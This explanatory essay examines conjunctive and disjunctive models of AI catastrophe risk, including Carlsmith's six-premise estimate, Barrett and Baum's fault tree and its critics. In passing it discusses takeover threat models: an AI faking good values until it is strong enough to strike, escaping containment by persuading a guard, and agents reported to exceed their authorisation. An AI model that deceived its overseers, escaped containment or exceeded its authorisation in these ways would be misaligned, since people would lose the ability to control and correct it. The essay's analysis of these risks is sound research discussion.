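# Conjunctive and disjunctive models of AI risk, and what follows when one step fails

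## What makes a risk model conjunctive or disjunctive?

An AI risk model breaks a catastrophe from advanced AI into parts, so that an analyst can judge each part and combine the judgements into one probability. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built such a model from six things that must all go wrong for disaster to follow. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 from a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90 per cent, and Carlsmith's figure was far lower.

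The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses the two as its standard examples. In a conjunctive model the outcome occurs only if every listed condition holds, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. Soares's model counts as disjunctive because, if survival needs everything on his list, the failure of any single item brings ruin. Sotala starts from the disjunctive form in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He describes several routes by which an AI might become dangerously capable and several by which it might gain autonomy, and argues that things could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could end in disaster.

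A risk model's form does not mathematically determine the probability it produces, although multiplying many probabilities can bring the result close to zero and combining many separate dangers can bring it close to one. Whether people estimate the probabilities in such lists badly is a question for experiments.

### Combining probabilities

In probability theory, an event is anything that either happens or does not, such as "a company builds a superhuman AI by 2040". P(A) is the probability of event A. The complement, "not A", is the event that A does not happen, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. If A is "the AI has goals its makers did not intend" and B is "the AI resists being switched off", then P(B | A) may be far higher than P(B).

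For several events together, the chain rule holds:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each factor is conditional on the events to its left. Multiplying the plain probabilities P(A), P(B) and P(C) gives the right answer if the events are independent, meaning that whether some of them occur doesn't change the probability of the others. Otherwise it generally gives the wrong answer.

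The union, "A or B", occurs if at least one of the two events does, and it includes the case where both do:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A) and P(B) both include the futures in which both events happen, so the subtraction keeps those futures from being counted twice.

Even without knowing how A and B depend on each other, we can bound the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B". "A and B" can't be more likely than the less likely of the two, because it requires both to happen. "A or B" is at least as likely as the more likely of the two. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and B has a probability of 0.7. The probability of "A and B" is then at most 0.6, and it is at least 0.3 because the two probabilities sum to 1.3, so the events must overlap by at least that much. The probability of "A or B" is between 0.7 and 1. If A and B were independent, the probabilities would be 0.42 and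 0.88, but we can't infer independence from the individual probabilities alone.

Within these bounds, a conjunction can still be very likely. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to Soares, gives the example of ten conditions, each with a probability of 0.99. If they are independent, all ten hold about 90 per cent of the time. By contrast, the probability that at least one of ten dangers occurs, at 1 per cent each, can never exceed 10 per cent. Safety engineers know the pattern from practice. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that severe accidents can come from several likely and nearly harmless events occurring together, and that such combinations often reduce safety more than the rare single mishap does.

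### One event, two lists

"Not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". If a disaster needs both A and B, it doesn't happen exactly when at least one of them is missing. With the invented numbers above, if A and B are independent, the disaster has probability 0.42. The probability that at least one is missing is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.58, and the two probabilities sum to one. Similarly, "not (A or B)" means "not A and not B".

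Any conjunctive model of a disaster can be rewritten as a disjunctive model of its absence, and vice versa. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* traces Soares's argument to this step. Soares breaks successful alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend) into conditions that must all hold, then concludes that there are many ways to fail, because missing any one condition is enough. The step is valid, but the final probability depends on how likely each condition is given the others, and the reply argues that some of them look quite likely once the rest have been met.

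Two analysts who mean the same event and accept the same conditional probabilities will therefore reach the same answer from either list. They don't mean the same event if one lists what a good future requires and the other lists what extinction requires, because humanity could avoid extinction and still have a bad future. If they do mean the same event and their answers still differ, they must disagree about the probabilities or about whether a list is complete.

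A list of the conditions necessary for disaster can be incomplete in two ways, with opposite effects on the estimate. It can omit a necessary condition, which in effect gives that condition probability one and makes disaster look too likely. It can also leave out a route to disaster that avoids one of the listed conditions, which makes disaster look too unlikely. The effects are reversed for a list of what survival requires. Omitting a requirement understates the danger, while including an unnecessary one overstates it. A critic of a low estimate should therefore look for ways disaster could happen without one of the listed conditions, and a critic of a high estimate should look for survival requirements that aren't necessary.

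The probability rules don't help with drawing up the list, which depends on where the analyst sets the system's outer boundary. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats this choice as perhaps the most vital decision in defining a system, because it determines how comprehensive the analysis is. For example, if someone can't hear a telephone ring from a far room, the system is little more than the phone on the desk. If the problem is static on the line, the system has to include much more.

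### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear and aerospace industries later adopted it. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, the "top event", at the top of a diagram and traces its causes down to basic events that need no further breakdown. Logic gates join each layer to the one above. *AND* and *OR* have the same meaning as in the formulas. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) defines an AND gate as one whose output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate as one whose output occurs if at least one input occurs. The output of a k-of-N gate occurs if at least k of its N inputs occur. For example, such a gate with k = 2 can represent the loss of an aircraft that can fly with one dead engine but not with two.

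*Towards Formal Fault Tree Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2015) restates the gates in a form a computer can check, with AND as the intersection of the input events and OR as their union. The complement of an AND gate is called NAND, and its output occurs when at least one input does not occur. This is the equivalence from the last section in engineers' notation. Engineers also use it to build whole trees, such as the "success trees" in the NASA handbook, which are the logical complements of fault trees.

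Component failures usually have tiny probabilities, so engineers can estimate the probability of an OR gate's output by adding the probabilities of its inputs and ignoring the overlap. This works poorly for AI risk, where estimates often run to tens of per cent and the sum can exceed one.

A small tree shows the parts working together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a disaster needs an AI with unsafe goals (U) and a failure of containment (F), and suppose containment fails if the AI finds a technical flaw (T) or talks a human guard into releasing it (G). The top gate is an AND and the lower gate an OR. Let P(U) be 0.5. Given unsafe goals, let T have probability 0.2 and G 0.3, with a probability of 0.1 that both happen. That overlap is larger than independence would give (0.06), on the thought that a careless laboratory tends to leave both doors open. Then:

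P(F | U) = 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4

P(disaster) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The same tree also gives the probability of survival. Either the AI's goals are safe (probability 0.5), or they are unsafe and containment holds against both routes (probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). These add up to 0.8, which is 1 minus the 0.2 probability of catastrophe.

Changing the form did not change the risk estimate, but small mistakes in the content can change it considerably. Suppose that an AI with safe goals breaks containment only by accident, with probability 0.1. Containment then fails 25 per cent of the time overall. An analyst who multiplies 0.5 by this overall rate instead of P(F | U) reports a risk of 0.125 and misses more than a third of the true 0.2. Or suppose that outsiders can also steal the AI and release it, and that this third route raises P(F | U) to 0.6. The true risk is then 0.3. An analyst who leaves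 theft off the list of failures gets a risk of 0.2, and one who leaves "nobody steals it" off the list of requirements makes the same error, getting a 0.8 probability of avoiding the harm.

Early in the Apollo programme, according to the handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues, NASA wanted to know the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. The calculated probability was so low that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came back. The handbook describes the calculation only as "a risk, or reliability, calculation of some sort", so readers can't tell whether the list or the inputs were at fault.

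### Barrett and Baum's pathway model

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) introduced fault trees to AI risk. In its scenario, a "seed AI" improves itself, and its successors do the same until one is far more intelligent than humans in every respect. This superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world completely, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe.

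The upper part of the tree is purely conjunctive because six conditions must all hold. Three give the AI its advantage: superintelligence by self-improvement is possible, humans build a seed AI, and containment fails. The other three make its actions unsafe: humans fail to give it safe goals, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

Further down, the tree branches into alternatives. A seed AI might come from a new design or from whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, and Barrett and Baum add a catch-all for anything else. Emulation has its own AND, since it needs a brain scan, a translation of the scan into digital form and a running simulation. Attempts at goal safety can fail because nobody tries, because the theory is wrong, because programmers implement it badly, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason, and each kind of failure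 can come before or during the AI's rise. The model has three lines of such attempts, so this part of the tree has 30 separate points of failure at the bottom. The model therefore looks conjunctive at the top and disjunctive at the bottom.

Barrett and Baum could not decide whether some gates should be AND or OR. One such gate covers four kinds of measure that designers might build into a seed AI before launch, which are safe goals, goals that stay stable through self-improvement, openness to correction along the way, and a catch-all category. The gate should be an AND if any one measure is enough for safety, because all four must then fail, and an OR if safety needs all four, because a single failure is then enough. They labeled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that a modeller could assign a probability to each reading. If each measure had an independent 0.5 chance of failing, a figure invented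 for illustration, the probability of failure at this gate would be about 0.06 under the AND reading and about 0.94 under the OR reading.

Even careful authors can confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, then restate the condition with "and". The "and" fits their definition of containment better, because either barrier alone would keep the AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

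They put no probabilities in the tree. A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned probabilities to its six conditions in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They based three on a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and set the other three to one for convenience. Bostrom thinks a weak AI could fake good values until it is strong enough to strike, while Goertzel expects it to give itself away before it learns to deceive. Bostrom also considers it harder than Goertzel does to teach an AI human values. Finally, Bostrom expects an AI to preserve whatever goals it has, whereas Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared ones. Baum and colleagues chose the weights in the last column using their own judgement.

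| Condition | On Bostrom's view | On Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Bostrom's column multiplies to about 0.51, Goertzel's to 0.1, and the weighted mixture comes to about 0.25. The same tree, with every gate unchanged, can therefore give results that differ by a factor of five.

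Baum and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, made with little effort, and think 0.25 is probably too high, mainly because the creation of a seed AI is far from certain. The tree covers only one scenario and leaves out disasters that involve no self-improving superintelligence, so even if 0.25 were sound, the total risk from AI could be higher.

They also write that, since all the gates are ANDs, the probability of catastrophe is "simply the product" of the six. That holds only if the conditions are independent or each number is conditional on the others to its left. For example, they get about 0.26 by weighting the two experts equally on each condition separately. But an expert who is right about one condition may well be right about the next. If there is an even chance that Bostrom is right about all three and an even chance that Goertzel is, the probability is the average of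 0.51 and 0.1, or about 0.31.

Their discussion of confinement, which means cutting an AI off from the outside world, raises the same difficulty for policy. Strong confinement makes a containment failure less likely, but it could also make unsafe goals more likely by depriving the AI of human contact from which it might learn acceptable values. Bostrom favours strict isolation and Goertzel favours an open project, and Baum and colleagues read them as emphasising different factors in the same product.

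## How does multiplying six steps produce an estimate?

Baum and colleagues set three of their six conditions to a probability of one, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave every step of his chain a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) below one. In this report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he asked how likely it was that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, which he defined as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to find out whether the claims were true.

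### The six premises

The six steps concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough to predict what it would gain from power over people.

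He counts a system as safe if it is "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking), meaning that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually receives. This standard is weaker than full alignment, because a system with bad objectives can meet it if its users keep it out of situations where it would act on those objectives.

Each credence in the table below is conditional on all the premises above it being true. Multiplying the credences gives the last two columns.

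| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Chance that the chain gets this far | Chance that it stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment: practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
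| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. The last column adds up to the other 95 per cent. More than a third of that comes from futures in which nobody can build an APS system by 2070, and what happens after 2070 in those futures remains open.

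The feasibility figure is based on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. He doesn't defend the forecast in the report and invites readers to substitute their own.

For incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. Both might also appear as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. The remaining 20 per cent comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the same work without forming a single planner. He counts incentives to build something even when people would prefer an alternative that no one can build. For example, if people want tables and the only ones anyone can build are flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables.

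Carlsmith found the alignment premise much harder to judge. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, especially when developers select systems for good measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But practical alignment may not be that hard. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking could help a lot, ordinary testing should expose many problems, and a company that releases a dangerous product risks lawsuits and public anger. A system could pretend to be safe until its release, but he thinks this would require a fairly specific pattern of motives, and the pretence would have to go undetected. However, developers may overrate their ability to control a very profitable system, or knowingly release a dangerous one because a competitor otherwise will. He gave the premise a probability of 40 per cent.

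Once misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones and tempting to use, he thinks serious harm becomes likely, because many actors will have access to them and some will be careless. He gives the damage premise only 65 per cent because he expects smaller failures to come first and alert people, and because everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He gives the next premise 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the disempowerment of humanity. But he adds that a world with that much damage from misaligned AI would already be in a dire position. He says he hasn't thought much about the final premise, which he puts at 95 per cent.

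Multiplying the credences is valid because they are conditional. The product covers only catastrophes that satisfy all six premises, so Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that fail to satisfy one of them.

### How far the product moves

Changing any one factor in a product by some proportion changes the whole product by the same proportion. Raising the alignment credence by a tenth, from 40 to 44 per cent, lifts the total from 5.1 to about 5.7 per cent. Raising the incentives credence by a tenth, from 80 to 88 per cent, has the same effect.

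People usually think in percentage points, though, and a ten-point increase matters more for a low factor than for a high one. Adding ten points to alignment multiplies the total by 1.25, while adding ten to incentives multiplies it by only 1.125. The low factors also have more room to rise. If the catastrophe premise became certain, the total would go from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent, whereas certainty about alignment alone, or disempowerment alone, would take it to 12.8 per cent. But lowering any one factor close to zero brings the total close to zero.

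Errors in the same direction compound quickly. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Six equal credences of 46 per cent would give roughly the low figure and six of 86 per cent the high one, so someone who finds each step a little less likely than not and someone who finds each step fairly likely will differ by a factor of about forty. Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind, and he asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly.

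He also tried a shorter chain, partly to check whether the result depended on the number of premises. It has three steps: APS systems are feasible (65 per cent), aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35 per cent), and the misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20 per cent). The alignment figure is lower than before because this version doesn't assume strong incentives. The product is 4.6 per cent, which he again rounds to 5.

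Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the three-premise version shouldn't have a lower probability, but it has a slightly lower one. The gap is too small to matter given how loosely Carlsmith held the inputs. The closeness of the two results isn't strong evidence that the estimate is sound. Carlsmith had already worked out the six-premise version and was used to thinking in its terms, and he doubted that redoing the estimate with three premises did much to remove any bias.

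In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, without specifying which premises had changed. If only one did, it must have been alignment or disempowerment, rising from 40 to at least 78 per cent, because doubling the total through any other premise would require a credence above 100 per cent. Five smaller increases could have the same effect. Raising the first five credences to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 per cent, with the last unchanged, also gives 10 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the total alone whether he had changed one credence a lot or five a little.

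### Where the critics' numbers differ

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, used the same six premises and got 30 per cent. The ratios in the table show where the difference comes from.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Lifland's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 1.00 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 |
| Alignment | 40% | 75% | 1.88 |
| Damage | 65% | 90% | 1.38 |
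| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 2.00 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Product | 5.1% | 30% | 5.84 |

The ratios multiply to a nearly sixfold gap, with alignment and disempowerment accounting for a factor of 3.75. Carlsmith's estimate would be 19 per cent if he adopted Lifland's figures for only those two premises, and 8 per cent if he adopted them for only incentives and damage.

The two therefore agree about how bad it would be to lose control to APS systems and when such systems might become feasible, so discussing AI timelines wouldn't bring their estimates closer. They disagree mostly about whether systems that are aligned in practice are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are tempting to use, and whether people could stop the damage from spreading. Lifland also gave 35 to 40 per cent for existential catastrophe through AI by any route, including routes outside the six premises.

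In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version of Carlsmith's chain 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. These figures are 1.3, 2.7 and 4.75 times the 65, 35 and 20 per cent they replace, so the timing premise again makes the least difference. Given that APS systems are feasible by 2070, Soares's figures put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent, compared with 7 per cent using the figures he replaced.

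Nearly two-thirds of the survival probability in Soares's figures comes from the feasibility step failing, which he describes as having "more time than I expect". He called the numbers quick and dirty, and thought 77 per cent was probably too low. He also used his own, broader idea of a dangerous AI system, one that can reason long and deeply enough to reach catastrophic technologies, so the two men weren't assigning probabilities to quite the same events.

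They disagree most about the last of the three premises, because Soares thinks the main thing an AI needs to gain overwhelming power is good enough thinking. In his view, an AI that understood protein folding well enough could design tiny machines that spread unnoticed through every human body and then killed everyone at once, and it could order the physical work over the internet. He also expects such abilities to arrive abruptly, because a design that is 90 per cent worked out doesn't have 90 per cent of the effect of a finished one.

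Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve by degrees. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. An AI that could almost build such machines might already do impressive things, and people would then see some of the danger before it became overwhelming. He also found it harder to describe how an AI could take over without nanotechnology, engineered biology or unlimited hacking ability. An estimate of 95 per cent is easier to defend than 20 if overwhelming power comes suddenly and from thought alone, because people then have few chances to correct a mistake. The lower estimate becomes more plausible if that power comes slowly and depends on factories, money and human help.

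### When a premise comes true

A forecast like this changes even if nobody learns anything about alignment. Every catastrophe in the chain requires APS systems to be feasible. If they turn out to be feasible, we divide the 5.1 per cent by 0.65 and get 7.9 per cent. If strong incentives to build them turn out to exist as well, we divide again by 0.8 and get 9.9 per cent. This is the same as replacing the first two factors with one:

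1 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

By October 2026 the evidence for the premise about incentives looks close to decisive. Several companies sell AI agents that break a goal into steps, write and run their own software and work for hours with little supervision, and many businesses pay for them. This counts against the main alternative Carlsmith had in mind, in which narrow, specialised systems handle most tasks. The evidence doesn't quite settle the premise as he worded it, because customers may want agents that can plan without wanting them to have strategic awareness. However, he thought strategic awareness might be a by-product of sophistication, in which case customers' wishes matter less.

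Feasibility is harder to judge because an APS system needs all three properties at once. Current agents clearly plan. Leading systems match or beat strong human specialists on some demanding tests in mathematics, hacking and persuasion, although tests are usually more clearly defined than the real-world work that brings power. Strategic awareness is the hardest to establish. A chatbot can explain why money and computing power help with almost any goal, but that doesn't show that an agent uses this knowledge in its own plans. Carlsmith admitted that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, and in 2026 people could reasonably disagree about whether a particular agent qualifies.

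That dispute has little effect on the total. For example, someone who put feasibility at 90 per cent and incentives at 95 per cent would get 8.4 per cent instead of 9.9.

The later credences matter more, and they may not stay fixed. They already assume that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them, so learning only that both are true gives no reason to change them. In practice, we would also learn when the systems arrived, what kind of systems they are and how they behave, and this could change the credences. The 40 per cent for alignment averages over arrival dates up to 2070, and one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope was that fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem. If APS systems come in the 2020s, researchers will have had only a small part of that time. Soares, too, said that he would give much better odds if human-level AI came after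 2070.

Evidence about how AI systems behave can raise or lower the later credences. Developers have reported agents that exceeded their authorisation. These reports suggest that systems attractive enough to build can still be misaligned, which supports the alignment premise. They are also the kind of early warning that Carlsmith expected to prompt recalls, regulation and better safety practice. If people respond well, the damage and disempowerment premises become less likely.

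Two invented examples show how much the total depends on how the later probabilities change once the first two premises are certain. If early arrival raises the probabilities of the alignment and disempowerment premises from 40 to 50 per cent each, the total is 15.4 per cent. If the alignment premise instead stays at 40 per cent, while a strong response to early failures lowers the probability of the damage premise to 45 per cent and that of the disempowerment premise to 30, the total is 5.1 per cent, the same as the original estimate.

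### Uncertain inputs

Carlsmith multiplied single numbers, but he was unsure of each one. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Alex Bates argued that this uncertainty changes the answer. Bates took his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when common estimates suggest there should be many.

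Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's chain with some changes. He took the invention of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board) as given, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a question to separate AI that nobody controls from AI that someone deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2, 72.8, 62.5, 85.1, 57.0 and 87.2 per cent, which multiply to 18.7 per cent. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2 per cent.

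The self-described experts' answers multiplied to 29.6 per cent. Bates attributes almost all of the difference from the whole group's estimate to one question, whether a misbehaving AI could go on to disempower humanity, where the experts averaged 75.9 per cent and the whole group 57.0. But on a logarithmic scale, where each question's contribution can be added to the others, that question accounts for about three-fifths of the gap, and the question on deliberate misuse for about another fifth. Lifland and Carlsmith also disagreed most about disempowerment.

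Bates then built artificial forecasts. For each question he picked one respondent's answer at random, so that a single forecast might combine six people's views. He multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, while around 5 per cent of them were at 50 per cent or more. As his headline figure he took the geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6 per cent. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.)

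A small example shows why the results bunch at the low end. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the other. There are four equally likely combinations:

- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The mean of the four products is 25 per cent and the median is 9 per cent. Three of the products are well below the mean, and the fourth is far above it. A high factor can't make up for a low one, because a low factor divides the product by ten while a high factor leaves it almost unchanged.

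The skew grows with the number of steps. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6 per cent and the median is 0.07 per cent. Only 7 of the 64 combinations exceed the mean, and the one with all six steps at 90 per cent accounts for more than half of the mean. The skew also requires wide uncertainty about the inputs. When Bates varied each of Carlsmith's credences by no more than 1 per cent, the results stayed close to the original estimate.

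He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. The Future Fund had put the risk at about 15 per cent given AGI, and had said that a figure as low as 3 per cent would substantially change its direction. Its choice of how to summarise the 5,000 results could therefore affect whether it changed direction.

Someone deciding what to do about a danger needs its overall probability, which is the mean across possible worlds. It equals the chance of each world multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that world, added up over all the worlds. In the two-step example that gives 25 per cent. Most of the combinations are at or below 9 per cent, but a person who offered bets at 9 per cent would lose money on average. On Bates's own results, 1.6 per cent is also too low to be the overall probability. If 5 per cent of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50 per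 cent, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails here because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were estimating a number of civilisations, and the average number doesn't show how likely it is that there are any. If a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and none, the average is five billion, yet nobody should be surprised by an empty sky, which had a 50 per cent chance. In the AI case the uncertain quantity is already a probability, so its average is the probability of the catastrophe.

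The simple mean of the 5,000 artificial forecasts was about 9.6 per cent. Multiplying the simple averages of the six sets of answers, without any random sampling, gives almost the same result, 9.7 per cent, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. So treating the inputs as uncertain did not lower the mean. The original 18.7 per cent was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each question by their odds, which gives more weight to answers close to 100 per cent. The estimate fell to 1.6 per cent because he also averaged the final results by their odds, and most of the extreme values among them were near zero. That figure depends heavily on extreme answers, and rose to about 7 per cent when he left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

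Even the 9.6 per cent may be too low as a summary of what the respondents believed. Random mixing treats a person's answers as unrelated, much as Baum and colleagues did when they weighted Bostrom and Goertzel separately on each condition. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers first and then averaged the results, he got about 17.3 per cent. He acknowledged that his method breaks down easily when the inputs are correlated. He also said the weakest part of his argument was the assumption that a survey of people interested in AI risk can stand in for a reliable distribution of the risk itself.

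He was right, though, that the spread can matter for decisions when someone can find out which world they are in and act differently in each. Bates suggests that in a high-risk world we might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI for safety, while in a low-risk world we might treat AGI more like natural pandemics.

The value of finding out can be worked out for the two-step example. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units and a perfect safeguard costs 15. With no further information, buying the safeguard is the better choice, because the expected loss without it is 25. Someone who relied on the median of 9 would wrongly leave it. Now suppose that research could reveal which of the four combinations is real. We would buy the safeguard only in the 81 per cent case and accept the risk in the others, at an average cost of 8.5 units:

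(15 + 9 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 8.5

The research would therefore be worth up to 6.5 units. Until someone does it, buying the safeguard is still the right choice, even though in three of the four cases it will cost more than the risk it removes.

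## Does a chain of steps bias the estimate?

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5 per cent was far too low, and he blamed both the method and the individual probabilities. An analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by breaking it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this habit the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016.

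### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician behind FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out Yudkowsky's criticism, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each stage, and six even chances multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

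By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Even odds at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 75 per cent. That price implied something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Yudkowsky objected to still giving Trump even odds at each of the last two stages after he had come through four. He didn't object to a low estimate made in advance, since Trump's success surprised many people.

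This comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because people betting in March knew how easily Trump had passed the first four stages and who was left to oppose him. If he had barely passed them, the market might have put him at 40 per cent. But it is hard to believe that a candidate who survives four stages out of six, even narrowly, has no better chance at the fifth than he seemed to have the previous summer.

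Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, give a simpler reason to doubt the 1 in 64 estimate of Trump's chances. Seventeen candidates entered the race, and each faced similar hurdles. If each had a 1 in 64 chance, their chances would add up to only 27 per cent, although one of them was almost certain to win. Equal shares would have given each about 6 per cent, and Trump was leading the polls. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam blame the dependence between stages, because the qualities that win one stage help to win the next, and a victory also creates momentum.

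Silver later explained that his early forecasts relied on "educated guesses" instead of a statistical model, and that he thought they were overconfident, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. In his post-mortem, quoted in the discussion thread *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he put a suitable figure at 10 or 15 per cent. Six stages at about 70 per cent each would give a figure in that range, so a moderate error repeated six times is enough to explain the 2 per cent.

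A single nomination provides some evidence about the method, but not much. Trump's victory favours a forecaster who said 12 per cent over one who said 2 per cent by a factor of six. Silver also seems to have stopped following his own chain. Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) reports that Silver's figure was 12 or 13 per cent just before the voting began, while even chances at the four remaining stages would have given 6. Wang (2016) argued in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver went beyond them. If so, Silver may have reached his conclusion on other grounds and used the six stages to justify it.

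Yudkowsky's criticism therefore depends more on its reasoning than on its example. He argues that people don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities.

### Updating on the earlier steps

Suppose an outcome, which could be a disaster or a success, needs five steps, and the world is equally likely to be "high" or "low". Each step has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a high world and a 10 per cent chance in a low one. Within either world the steps are independent. The numbers are invented.

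Before we know which world we are in, each step has this probability:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Someone who considers each step separately will answer 50 per cent five times, and the product is 3.1 per cent. To find the true probability, we work out the chance of all five steps in each world and then average:

P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

The true probability is about 30 per cent, more than nine times the first answer.

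The chain rule gives the same 30 per cent if we condition each step on the ones before it. The high world is nine times as likely as the low one to produce the first step, so when that step happens, the high world's probability rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If that step happens too, the low world's probability falls to about 1 per cent.

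| Step | Probability of the high world, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | Product so far | Product so far at 50% a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90% | 29.5% | 3.1% |

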